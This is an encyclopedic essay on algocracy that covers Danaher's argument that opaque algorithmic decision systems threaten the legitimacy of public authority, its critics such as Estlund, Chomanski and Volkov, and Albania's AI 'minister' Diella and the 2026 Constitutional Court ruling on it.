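# Algocracy and the Epistemic Authority of Algorithms over Human Decision-Makers

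## What is algocracy?

Algocracy is a system of governance in which computer algorithms structure and constrain how people interact with each other, with the data behind decisions, and with the people those decisions affect. An algorithm is a programmed series of steps that turns inputs into an output. The debate about algocracy mostly concerns public power. States increasingly rely on software to decide whom to audit or investigate and whose application to review first. Philosophers and lawyers ask whether such a state can still rightfully exercise authority over people who take little part in its decisions and may not understand them. They also ask whether it matters if the software is right more often than an official would be.

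### Origin of the term

The word "algocracy" comes from the sociology of work. In the early 2000s A. Aneesh, a sociologist of globalisation, was studying people in India who worked online for corporations in the United States, an arrangement he called "virtual migration" in the title of his 2006 book. Their jobs included insurance claims, accounting, transcription and software development. In *Global Labor*, Aneesh (2009) tried to explain what organised these workers, since no bureaucracy stretched across the two continents to supervise them directly.

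Aneesh used the term "algocracy" for a system in which software code steers what people do. Suppose a claims program shows the clerk certain fields in a certain order and rejects any entry outside a permitted range. No manager has to tell the clerk to follow the procedure, because the program leaves no other way to do the job. Aneesh compared this kind of control with two older ones, the market, where prices steer what people do, and bureaucracy, where laws and regulations do.

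The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), brought the term from the study of labour into political philosophy. He uses it for a governance system in which algorithms collect, collate and organise the data on which people typically make decisions, and help to process and communicate that data. The algorithms thereby shape what people inside the system can see and do, sometimes by packaging information in a particular way and sometimes by forcing changes in people's physical surroundings. Danaher stresses that the boundaries between markets, bureaucracies and algocracies are loose. A welfare office can keep its statutes, caseworkers and appeals procedure and still be partly algocratic if an algorithm sorts the files before any caseworker opens one.

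Danaher uses "algocracy" to describe a mundane practice that already exists. He sets aside, as something for the future, the possibility that machines will seize control of government and run it in their own interest. He intends the word to be neutral. "Bureaucracy" and "technocracy" have negative connotations, but "democracy" has the same ending and nobody hears it as an insult. He says algocratic systems can be faster and more accurate than the human arrangements they replace. His worry, which he calls the threat of algocracy, is that relying on such systems makes people participate less in public decisions and understand them less, which makes those decisions less legitimate.

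Most of what concerns him involves data mining, the search for useful patterns in very large datasets. An agency can mine data to understand the past, for example to find old cases of fraud, or to predict what somebody will do next. It can specify which patterns the software should look for or let the software find its own. If the software finds its own, it may single a person out by a criterion that no official chose.

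### In, on and out of the loop

Algocratic systems vary in how much of the work they leave to officials. The usual terms for this come from the debate over military drones, and Danaher applies them to a tax agency with a system that can search financial records for signs of evasion. With a human in the loop, the system selects targets for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it runs constantly, sorting incoming data, finding patterns and automatically issuing recommendations, or even arrest warrants and court summonses, and officials choose whether to follow them. With humans out of the loop, the software does everything from the first search to the summons, and no official needs to review it. Some ordinary administration already runs on automated systems of this sort. Danaher gives the example of a facial-recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving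 licences.

The tax and weapons versions do not match exactly. A weapon with a human on the loop can select a target and fire by itself, though the human can override it. Danaher's on-the-loop tax system still needs officials to carry out its recommendations, which by the weapons standard looks closer to having them in the loop. It therefore helps to ask of any real system who starts it and what happens if the official does nothing. An audit list that goes out unless somebody objects leaves the official with much less say than one that waits for a signature, even though the official may have the same formal power over both.

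Even an official whose approval is required may have little basis for judging an algorithm's recommendation. Danaher borrows the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's distinction between interpretable systems, whose reasons someone can explain in ordinary language, and non-interpretable ones, which rely on factors too complex for people to understand. If a tax system flags a bakery for an audit because its cash deposits are much larger than its flour purchases could explain, an official can check this and notice that the bakery also sells coffee, which could account for the extra cash. If the flag comes instead from a score that combines thousands of weak correlations, the official can still cancel the audit but has no good basis for deciding whether to do so.

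### Hiddenness and opacity

Public debate about such systems has mostly focused on privacy. Danaher uses the term "hiddenness concern" for the worry that people's data is collected covertly and used without their consent. This concern has led to a large literature and a fair amount of law. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms operators to store customer data for up to two years, ruling that it seriously interfered with private life and the protection of personal data.

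Opacity is a separate problem from hiddenness. A system is opaque when humans cannot understand its workings or its reasons. A taxpayer might willingly hand over all her bank statements and still be unable to find out why the system picked her. Conversely, an agency could gather data in secret but process it with a simple rule that anyone could follow. Danaher thinks opacity is at least as serious a problem as hiddenness, and complains that the few theorists who had begun to discuss it kept returning to the language of privacy.

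The sociologist Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy. A firm may guard its code as a trade secret, or an agency may withhold its criteria so that evaders cannot work around them. The second is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it would help them little. The third is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. In machine learning, a training procedure, not a programmer, derives the rules that turn inputs into outputs from large amounts of data. The resulting model may combine its variables in ways that match no concept a person would use, so even an engineer with complete access to it may be unable to say why one taxpayer scored higher than another.

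Different sources of opacity need different remedies. A court or a legislature can end secrecy, at least in principle. Training, or an expert acting on the citizen's behalf, can make up for missing skill. These remedies do little when a model's own makers cannot explain it.

Like Burrell, Danaher lists secrecy and machine learning as obstacles to understanding algorithms. He adds another, which is that new algorithms are built on older ones written by different teams, and the useful output comes from the interaction of all of them. Someone might be able to take the whole system apart and understand it, but this would be extremely slow. On technical skill, he notes in passing that when computer scientists call a model interpretable, they often mean that suitably trained colleagues can interpret it. This matters for politics because a model that only experts can interpret isn't enough for a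 citizen facing a tax audit.

### What makes a decision procedure legitimate

Whether opacity is a political problem or only an engineering one depends on what gives public authorities the right to decide. Tax agencies, courts and welfare offices coerce people by taking money, restricting liberty and withholding benefits. Legitimacy is the property a public decision procedure needs in order to coerce people rightfully. Philosophers disagree about what gives a procedure legitimacy.

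Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure's legitimacy entirely by how well it achieves aims such as reducing crime or increasing well-being. They would judge a tax-audit system by how much evasion it catches and how many honest people it leaves alone. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can easily know the ideal outcome in advance. They look for virtues that a procedure has regardless of its results, such as whether the people it affects can understand what is happening and contribute to the decision. They would ask whether audited taxpayers can learn the grounds for the audit and respond to them.

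Danaher holds a mixed view, on which both outcomes and procedure count. He argues that each pure view permits things few people would accept. If only outcomes mattered, investigators could treat a witness cruelly as long as this led to a more accurate decision. A purely procedural view would leave no grounds for criticizing a hearing that treated everyone with respect but clearly led to a bad decision. Danaher concedes that instrumentalists would probably count the witness's suffering as an outcome, but he takes this reply as a sign that the line between outcome and procedure is blurry. The mixed view does not require drawing that line, because the witness's treatment matters on either side of it.

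However, the mixed view gives no automatic answer when its two standards conflict. An audit system might catch more evaders than any official could, yet be impossible for anyone to understand. Danaher's argument about legitimacy arises from such cases. How hard they are to resolve depends partly on whether the system is an epistemic authority, a source whose judgment people have good reason to adopt in place of their own because it is more likely to be right.

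### Diella, a minister by title

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. Public contracts have long been a source of scandal in Albania, and the country's reputation for corruption has slowed its attempt to join the European Union. The government gave no details about human oversight or the risk of manipulation. Taken literally, the announcement meant that software would pick the winners with no human in the loop.

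Diella was already in use as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The presidential decrees that followed Rama's announcement were more modest than the announcement, and made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister for artificial intelligence.

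A year later there was little sign of the promised work on tenders. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), drawing on a report by the news agency EFE, said the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of public procurement said the system was still in development, and Diella had no ministry, staff or budget. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026), which carried the same EFE report, included an expert's opinion that Diella was a standard electronic service with a human face and name.

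Prosecutors were investigating the heads of AKSHI on suspicion of rigging the agency's tenders. Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts, and no court had convicted anyone, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The case is still relevant to the promise of incorruptible procurement. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation, told the project that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and verify its results.

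Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. The Court rejected the request by majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and as a tool for processing procurement data faster. They found that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. They also held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to public bodies and officials, and that whoever holds the power remains responsible for anything done through the system.

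ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the Court turned the request down because of the limits of its jurisdiction, without confirming that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

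On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, with a video message in Diella's voice. In the message, reproduced in 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government claimed that Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025, now about 20,000 a day, and had helped issue more than 160,000 electronically sealed documents. These are the government's own figures for the portal. On procurement, the message included only the claim that Diella now has the task of helping to transform it. Rama was more specific at the same event, but spoke mostly in the future tense. According to Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, he said that artificial intelligence will analyse risk and prepare documentation, and that Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer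 have to collect papers. He said that work on the new system was starting.

As of late 2026, Diella has the title of minister but no documented power to award a contract. A commentary by TRT World, which calls Diella a supervised workflow tool, notes that algorithms have for years flagged tax returns for audit and prioritized welfare cases under the label of "decision support". These systems hold no office, but they affect whose file an official opens. They are algocratic on Danaher's definition, and so, to a small degree, is Diella's work on the portal, where it directs people to a service and prepares their documents.

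Diella's part in procurement could also grow without announcement. If the planned risk analysis ranks bidders, and officials look closely only at those it marks as suspicious, the software will influence who wins contracts even though it has no legal power to award them. The Court's ruling would still hold, because it settles which official must answer for a decision. How much that official decides will depend on what the system shows them, how long they have to review it, and whether they have grounds to disagree.

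## Why might algorithmic rule threaten legitimacy?

Danaher modelled his argument on an older one about human experts. Voters in a democracy decide questions that many of them know little about, and philosophers since Plato have asked why the people who know most should not decide instead. Rule by people favoured for their greater knowledge is called epistocracy. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, opposes it but thinks democrats usually oppose it for the wrong reasons.

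### Estlund's threat of epistocracy

Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), broke the case for rule by experts into separate claims, to see which of them a democrat should reject. Danaher restates the case in terms of legitimacy:

1. There are right outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people ought to judge public decision procedures.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
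3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, in any society, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when an epistemic elite holds the authority.

Danaher finds one normative claim in this argument, that outcomes confer legitimacy, and two factual ones. The factual claims are that some group has this superior knowledge, and that giving it power would bring society closer to the right outcomes. The argument is a threat because people who judge governments by results may have to accept its conclusion.

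Estlund grants that political questions have better and worse answers. He means this in an ordinary sense, in which anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already believes in at least one political truth. He also grants that some people know such truths better than others. He thinks this is compatible with equality, because people can deserve equal regard without being equally wise.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, rejects the inference from expertise to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to create duties by giving commands. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority needs a basis other than consent, and expertise alone does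 not provide one.

Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Suppose one religion is true, and its followers therefore know best what the law should be. Citizens who mistakenly doubt that religion would still have no reason they could accept for obeying its followers. Estlund does not list every qualified view. He excludes crazy and vicious views, and the view that one's own race has a right to rule others, but he includes many that are merely mistaken.

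In the earlier paper, Estlund asked who will know the knowers. A driver can tell a good mechanic from a bad one because everybody agrees that a car should run smoothly. In politics, people disagree about the goals themselves, such as whether to punish criminals more or less harshly, so they have no agreed test of success for identifying experts. Estlund allows that some citizens may recognise an expert anyway, but others could reasonably fail to, and they would then live under a power that nobody had justified to them.

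Results still matter to Estlund. He points out that if only fairness counted, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, since everyone would equally have no influence over the outcome. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials have some tendency to get things right. On his view, democracy has authority because it is the most reliable procedure among those that meet the acceptability condition. Some procedures that fail the condition may be more accurate, but that does not give them authority.

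Much depends on that condition, yet Estlund (2011) conceded in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* that he had said little in its favour beyond defending it against objections. His conclusion that epistocracy is unjustifiable is nonetheless the standard view in democratic theory, according to Landa and Pevnick (2019). They say it rests on the claims that people will reasonably disagree about who the superior citizens are, and that a superior group may have biases, perhaps unintended, that spoil its decisions.

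Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, tries to avoid the expert/boss objection. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports his argument that the state should not let uninformed and irrational people vote. He starts from the idea that incompetence can disqualify people from power, which could be true even if competence entitles nobody to it. A defender of algorithms could similarly argue that careless or biased officials should lose a power, without claiming that any software has earned it. But this leaves open who or what should have the power instead.

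### From expert people to expert systems

Estlund pictures the experts as a stable group of generally superior people. An algorithm is not a group of people, so Danaher needs a wider notion of epistocracy. He takes it from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argued in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that people can know better only on one kind of question, only for a limited time, or only when they act together. For example, a referendum might give judges' votes extra weight on criminal justice and teachers' votes extra weight on schools, so the same citizen would count as an expert in some votes but not others.

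A group can even know better when none of its members is much good. The classic example is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose *n* people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has probability *p* of being right. The probability that more than half of them are right is

$$P=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, and 0 if *p* is below it. With *p* at 0.51, Estlund gives a probability of about 0.74 for a thousand voters and 0.98 for ten thousand. Each voter is barely better than a coin flip, so the reliability comes from combining their votes. However, Estlund warns that nobody can publicly establish that the average voter is better than chance without some independent access to the right answers.

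On the wider notion, a society moves towards epistocracy whenever it favours some set of deciders because they know better. Danaher extends this to algorithms. An agency may favour an algocratic system because it believes the system has better access to right outcomes than people working without it. He expects the trouble to begin this way, with officials who are impressed, often correctly, by a system's speed and accuracy. (An agency that buys the same software only to save on salaries would presumably limit participation just as much, so the motive may matter less than Danaher's definition suggests.)

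The move from people to software changes the argument more than Danaher acknowledges. Unlike an epistocracy, a tax algorithm doesn't rank some citizens above others. A citizen could accept that it predicts evasion better than she does without accepting any other citizen as her superior. Its job is also closer to the mechanic's than to that of Plato's philosophers, because most people agree that audits should find evasion, even if they disagree about how many honest taxpayers an agency may bother. Estlund's worry about recognising the experts therefore has less force against an algorithm with a narrow task.

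Danaher relies on a different part of Estlund's theory. As he reads it, a procedure must be justified by reasons that the people subject to it can access and comprehend. This is stricter than requiring the justification to be acceptable to qualified points of view, since it could be acceptable in that sense even if many citizens never understood it. Human experts can also fail to meet the stricter requirement. Some have knowledge they cannot put into words, and others cannot explain their reasons clearly to the public. A group may succeed because of circumstances its members cannot articulate, and other people may keep deferring to it after forgetting why they started. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail the requirement.

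### Danaher's premises

His own argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for active participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of decision procedures.

The premise about what legitimacy requires is conceptual and normative, so no study of tax offices could refute it, and anyone who rejects it has to argue about what a state owes its citizens. A pure instrumentalist would reject it, but even an instrumentalist has some reason to care about participation. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people may resist a decision they had no part in, or put less effort into carrying it out. A wise ruler's best option can therefore be worse than a second-rate option that people choose for themselves. Likewise,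 an audit system that honest taxpayers resent could collect less than a cruder one they tolerate.

The premise about increasing reliance is an empirical claim about what happens in public bodies as they come to depend on software, so it could be true of a tax agency but not of a land registry.

Taken strictly, the word "must" conflicts with Danaher's mixed view, on which outcomes also count. It would make participation and comprehension necessary for legitimacy, so no gain in accuracy could compensate for losing them. Yet he later treats opacity as one drawback that people should weigh against a system's benefits. His argument fits the mixed view better if participation and comprehension add to legitimacy and losing them only reduces it. That loss would then be a reason against relying on algorithms, but better results might outweigh it.

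Participation can also be limited without being eliminated. A licensing office could let software approve routine applications and give a full hearing to everyone the software flags for refusal. Applicants would participate less often, but still where it mattered most to them. Danaher does not say how much participation a procedure can lose before it becomes illegitimate, which is perhaps why he speaks of a threat.

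People can also understand a decision process without participating in it, or the reverse. If a benefits office published a simple formula and applied it automatically, claimants would understand how their claims were decided but have no say in the decisions. If it held hearings about a score that nobody could explain, claimants could speak freely but wouldn't know what they had to answer. Danaher mostly has the unexplained score in mind.

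### The warehouse

To illustrate the empirical premise, Danaher describes the "chaotic storage" system in some of Amazon's large warehouses. People used to stock warehouses by grouping similar items, such as books or furniture, and then dividing each group further, for example alphabetically. Anyone who knew the scheme could find an item. Under chaotic storage, every arriving item gets a barcode, and an algorithm assigns it to whatever shelf has room, so a novel may end up beside a frying pan. The system apparently wastes less and moves stock faster. An algorithm also plots the route a worker follows to fill an order.

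The workers know what the system is for and roughly how it operates. But no human could keep track of all the barcodes and free spaces, so they cannot find stock without it. Danaher calls this "invisible barbed wire", a phrase he takes from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. People adopt a helpful system for good reasons and become trapped in it. Danaher fears the same could happen in government on a larger scale, as agencies begin with systems that are fairly easy to follow and gradually come to rely on ones beyond the limits of human reason.

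The warehouse is a good model of dependence. Its managers adopted the system for a sensible reason, but people could then no longer use the building without it. A tax agency could become similarly dependent if it stopped training inspectors to spot suspicious accounts and organised all its files around an algorithm's scores. Inspectors might keep their full legal power to overrule the software, but without it they would not know whom to audit.

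The warehouse is a weaker example of incomprehension. Each item goes where there is room, and the system records its location. Humans have difficulty keeping track because there are so many items and they move so quickly. Someone who asked why a frying pan was on a particular shelf could get a complete answer, and a worker who follows the route finds out immediately whether the pan is there. A taxpayer selected by a machine-learning model may get no comparable answer.

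The tax agency also coerces people, while storing goods in a warehouse does not. Amazon's workers are subject to the company's power, but they took the job and can leave it, at least formally, whereas taxpayers never agreed to the tax agency's power and cannot opt out of it. The warehouse can therefore support the claim that relying on algorithms reduces what people can do and understand by themselves, but not the claim that this reduction makes power illegitimate. The claim about legitimacy has to rest on what a state owes the people it coerces, and it is more plausible for a tax agency than for a warehouse.

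### How much people need to understand

Danaher thinks citizens need more than the partial understanding the warehouse workers have. He gives the example of a complicated system for detecting tax evasion, where it would not be enough for people to know that the system identifies likely evaders. In his view, a state that respects its citizens as moral equals cannot coerce them merely on the assurance that its system is more likely to reach good outcomes. They must be able to scrutinise and critically engage with the factors that make it so, though he does not ask for an extremely fine-grained understanding.

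The bakery whose cash deposits looked too large for its flour purchases shows roughly where this middle level might lie. If the baker is told only the general rationale, that the agency audits probable evaders, she has nothing to answer. At the finest level of detail, the program's code and the exact weight of every variable would help her little unless she could read them. If she learns that the system compares deposits with purchases, and that hers did not match, she can reply that she also sells coffee. She can also argue in public that the comparison is unfair to businesses whose customers pay in cash. Danaher does not define the level he has in mind, but if comprehension is supposed to let people object, the explanation should presumably be about this detailed.

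To contest her own audit, the baker needs to know what counted against her, but to argue about the policy, she needs to know how the system treats everyone. Voters who have never been audited need to know this too. A letter explaining each decision to the person concerned could therefore give the baker what she needs to contest her audit and still leave the public unable to judge the system.

It is also unclear who must be able to understand how decisions are made. The standard could require that every affected person can understand this unaided, or only that the information is available to anyone willing to find help. Danaher leans towards the stricter standard because he is reluctant to let experts understand on everyone else's behalf. But few taxpayers could explain the tax code they already live under. Danaher admits that deference to experts is a normal part of public decisions, and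 replies that we should probably overcome it if we can.

This makes his standard hard to apply to algorithms alone. If citizens must understand without help, much of existing government already falls short, and algorithms make the problem worse. Letting citizens rely on help would make the standard easier to meet for existing government, but also for many algorithms.

### Why comprehensible systems are hard to secure

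If people need only a moderate level of understanding, agencies could try to build systems that provide it. Danaher accepts that this may be possible in principle, but he thinks it is exceptionally difficult in practice because of secrecy, machine learning, and the way software accumulates in layers.

A legislature could end the secrecy, but Danaher warns against underestimating the commercial and governmental interests that defend it. He notes that machine-learning researchers were working on more interpretable methods, but cites work from 2012 to 2015 suggesting that these involved trade-offs. This judgment depended on the state of the field at the time, so it is probably the step in his argument that new research could most easily overturn.

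The layers create a problem even for an agency that wants to be open. It might replace an opaque model with a simple scoring rule but feed the rule figures from older systems that nobody on its staff understands. The baker could learn that a "business risk" figure of 7 counted against her and still have no idea where the 7 came from. Danaher's obstacles are worse in combination for this sort of reason.

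None of this follows from the definition of algocracy. Suppose a city allocates public housing by a published points list, and a computer adds up the points and orders the queue. The system is algocratic, but applicants may understand its decisions better than those of the official who used to decide. Danaher's empirical premise is therefore most plausible as a prediction that government will move towards larger datasets, more machine learning and more layers. If agencies relied more on algorithms over time and the public understood their decisions better, that would be evidence against the premise.

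### Are programmers the real rulers?

Another objection is that the threat may come from the programmers who design these systems, or from the people who instruct them. Danaher says this looks right at first glance. Amazon's managers and designers, for example, wanted efficiency and built a system that organises the warehouse around it. In government, politicians would give programmers a specification for a goal such as reducing crime, and the programmers would use their superior knowledge to carry it out. On this account, a human elite rules citizens, and it is misleading to say that algorithms do.

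Danaher replies that even this elite may not understand the systems. He adds that the objection would offer no real comfort if it were correct, because the threat of algocracy would then become the threat of epistocracy, and giving political authority to programmers is also procedurally problematic.

Whether systems outgrow their makers' understanding is an empirical question, but the answer matters less than Danaher suggests, because people can control a system without understanding it in detail. The managers of a tax agency may not know why a model scored one bakery above another, but they can choose what the model predicts, what records it is trained on and how high a score leads to an audit. Citizens can ask them to defend those choices. Albania's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it held that whoever has the legal power remains responsible for what Diella does. But the managers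 still cannot tell the baker why the model gave her a high score, and they may not notice if it serves their aim by means they would never have approved.

Danaher's point about epistocracy is conceptual and depends on the case against expert rule. If that case is sound, a different problem of legitimacy remains even when programmers understand everything they build. Making the algorithm transparent would not solve it, because the complaint would be about who chose the programmers and who supervises them.

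Danaher defines an epistocracy as a system that favours people because they know better, and the people behind a public algorithm do not always fit that definition. The minister who sets its aim may hold office because her party won an election, and the firm that writes it may have won the contract with the lowest bid. Programmers fit the definition mainly when they make choices that the specification leaves to them, such as how a computer should measure whether someone is a "likely evader". If a programmer defines a likely evader as someone who resembles the people the agency has caught before, the agency will keep investigating the same kinds of people. The programmer may never have thought of this as a political decision.

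## Is opacity what makes algorithmic rule illegitimate?

Danaher's argument works only if legitimacy requires comprehension. Some critics reply that no real government meets that requirement. Others accept that opaque government can be wrong, but think it is wrong because of something opacity leads to.

### A strong premise and a weak one

Bartek Chomanski's *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (2022) distinguishes two versions of the premise. On the strong version, a government's decisions have no legitimacy unless people can comprehend them and participate in an informed way. It follows that if algorithms are opaque, government by algorithm is illegitimate. On the weak version, a lack of comprehension and informed participation is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other considerations can outweigh that reason.

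He finds the weak version more plausible, and doubts that Danaher fully endorses the strong one. The weak version makes legitimacy, like comprehension, a matter of degree, and puts the burden of justification on the government. A tax agency using an opaque model, for example, would have to show what the public gains from it. Under the strong version, the agency could not use the model at all, no matter how much tax evasion it caught.

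### The consultation by helicopter

Chomanski doubts that it is enough for people to be able to understand a system in principle, as they can when an agency publishes its code and uses a simple model that a trained person can follow. He imagines a city, Springfield, whose charter requires a public consultation before the council makes any binding decision. The council advertises the meeting widely and lets anyone attend, but holds it in a place reachable only by helicopter. It then changes the law and claims to have followed the charter. He thinks the claim fails, and not only because the rich can more easily afford the flight. Holding the meeting there would still be wrong if everyone in Springfield had the same income, unless they could all easily afford to fly.

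Learning to understand algorithms also takes considerable time and effort, and people will do it only if they have the resources and a reason to bother. Most voters have little reason to, because one vote almost never changes an outcome, and so it can be rational to remain ignorant about policy. When some cities tried to involve residents in planning through digital mapping software, participation did not rise, probably because learning the software took more effort than people thought it was worth. Most voters have even less reason to learn about a system they never expect to encounter, such as one that estimates the risk of child abuse or advises judges on pre-trial detention. The people who do encounter such systems are often poor and less able to pay for the expertise. Chomanski concludes that governments have a presumptive duty not to decide by algorithm unless the people most likely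 to be affected are in a position to understand the basis of the decisions.

He considers educating only those communities. If the other voters choose at random, their votes cancel out and the informed minority decides the result. But education programmes often teach little, and uninformed voters may share a bias. If most of them overestimate welfare fraud, for example, they will outvote the claimants who know how the fraud detector works.

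Voter ignorance may matter less than this suggests, because people do not all need to understand a system at the same time. A baker has no reason to study audit software until the agency audits her, and then she has a strong one. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* compares people who contest decisions to fire alarms, because an agency learns from their complaints about faults it would otherwise miss. An accountant or a journalist who understands the system can alert everyone else. The test is therefore whether people who have a reason to investigate can do so with reasonable effort and expense, and in Springfield they could not.

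### Queen Oona and the sage

Chomanski then asks what officials themselves need to understand, using stories about a queen, Oona, who is trying you for a serious crime. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully and explains her reasons clearly and accurately. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and she wants to please the nobles. He bases these faults on research into real judges, including a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly lost.

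The realistic Oona now takes advice from a court sage, who says whether she thinks the defendant is guilty and how confident she is, but never explains why. Trustworthy independent auditors find that Oona judges more accurately with this advice. Oona still makes every decision herself, and Chomanski thinks the sage is clearly an improvement.

Suppose that with experience Oona develops a knack for judging that makes her still more accurate, but she cannot put it into words and so sometimes cannot explain her verdicts. This also looks like an improvement. In the last story she has no knack, but the auditors discover that the sage alone is more accurate than the two of them together, so Oona defers to the sage whenever they disagree. She is now exactly as accurate as the knack would have made her, and equally unable to explain some verdicts. Chomanski argues that if we accept the knack, we should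 accept the deference, and should also accept officials deferring to an opaque algorithm, provided we can be reasonably sure it is more accurate.

The two stories may still differ in a way that matters for legitimacy. The Oona with the knack exercises the judgment that comes with her office, and if her verdicts go wrong, everyone knows whose judgment failed. The Oona who always defers has the final say only in name. The example also relies heavily on auditors who somehow know which defendants were guilty, and Chomanski assumes that the greater accuracy does not come with more biased decisions.

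His paper reaches two conclusions that are in tension. Governments have a presumptive duty not to use algorithms that the people affected cannot understand, yet officials may defer to an algorithm that nobody understands. He resolves the tension by saying that the first conclusion rests on an implicit comparison with an ideal public. Real voters are mostly ignorant of how their governments make decisions, with or without algorithms. Perhaps, he writes, they have little to lose from algocracy, and we should ask instead whether it improves social outcomes.

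But this doesn't answer his own helicopter case. Even if hardly anyone in Springfield ever went to consultations, the council would still do wrong by moving them out of reach. The few people who wanted to attend could no longer do so, and the possibility that someone might turn up would no longer restrain councillors. Chomanski is correct that it would be unfair to compare algorithms with a well-informed public that does not exist. It would be fairer to compare a system that a determined citizen could investigate with one that nobody could.

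### Whom do the obligations bind?

Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but argues that it does so only because it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations to the public. For example, a minister who conceals why she refused a licence may breach a duty to give reasons, and the applicant may lose the chance to appeal.

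Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, since a scoring model cannot break a promise or mislead parliament. If so, the standards of legitimacy that philosophers developed for human government apply less strongly to algorithms. He thinks that anyone who believes algocracy is illegitimate needs a new argument, though he does not conclude that it is legitimate.

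One could reply that the obligations still bind the officials who deploy the algorithm. A tax agency that buys software still has a duty to treat the baker fairly, just as it would if it hired a contractor. Albania's Constitutional Court took the same view of Diella.

Other courts have reasoned similarly. *The contractual vacuum*, an analysis of how public bodies buy AI, describes a ruling by the District Court of The Hague on a Dutch framework for detecting welfare fraud by algorithm. The court held that the framework violated the right to private life because its interference with people's lives was not transparent or foreseeable enough. This fits the first half of Volkov's argument, since the lack of transparency mattered because it helped to violate a right. The ruling also shows that somebody, the Dutch state, was bound. Similarly, the UK Court of Appeal found a police force's use of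 facial recognition unlawful because of the force's own failures.

The reply works for any system that a public body runs, which covers every example so far. It's less clear whether it works for a political system that an algorithm oversees, the case Volkov asks about. If no official could alter the algorithm or switch it off, there might be nobody left in government who owed the public anything. But somebody would have set the system up, and handing coercive power to something that owes no one anything looks like a serious wrong in its own right. This wrong may be one source of the new argument he asks for, and it would exist even if people understood the algorithm perfectly.

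More practically, an agency can keep its obligations but lose the means of meeting them. According to *The contractual vacuum*, outsourcing leaves formal responsibility with the public authority but moves the facts a court needs to review a decision outside that authority. If the supplier holds the training data and changes the model in an update, the agency may be unable to say why it selected the baker, though it must still answer for selecting her. Here opacity does harm in the way Volkov describes, by preventing officials from doing something they owe the public.

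### Are officials easier to understand?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard, because human officials are opaque too. An official who refuses parole can give reasons, but these do not reveal the mental processes that produced the decision. Much of the decision may come from hunches and first impressions, and people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed applicant than to an unshaven one.

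Chomanski cites similar evidence from a study of judges setting bail. The judges mentioned a complex set of factors and always said they had considered the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendations. People may still feel that they understand judges. Young (2022) reports research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

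Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to regulators who want to see a system's internal workings, a standard nobody applies to judges. People normally justify what they do with a few sentences about what they believed and wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires the "intentional stance", and the paper argues that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take an analogous form. Instead of getting a list of numerical weights, the baker would learn that the system took her large cash deposits as a sign of undeclared sales.

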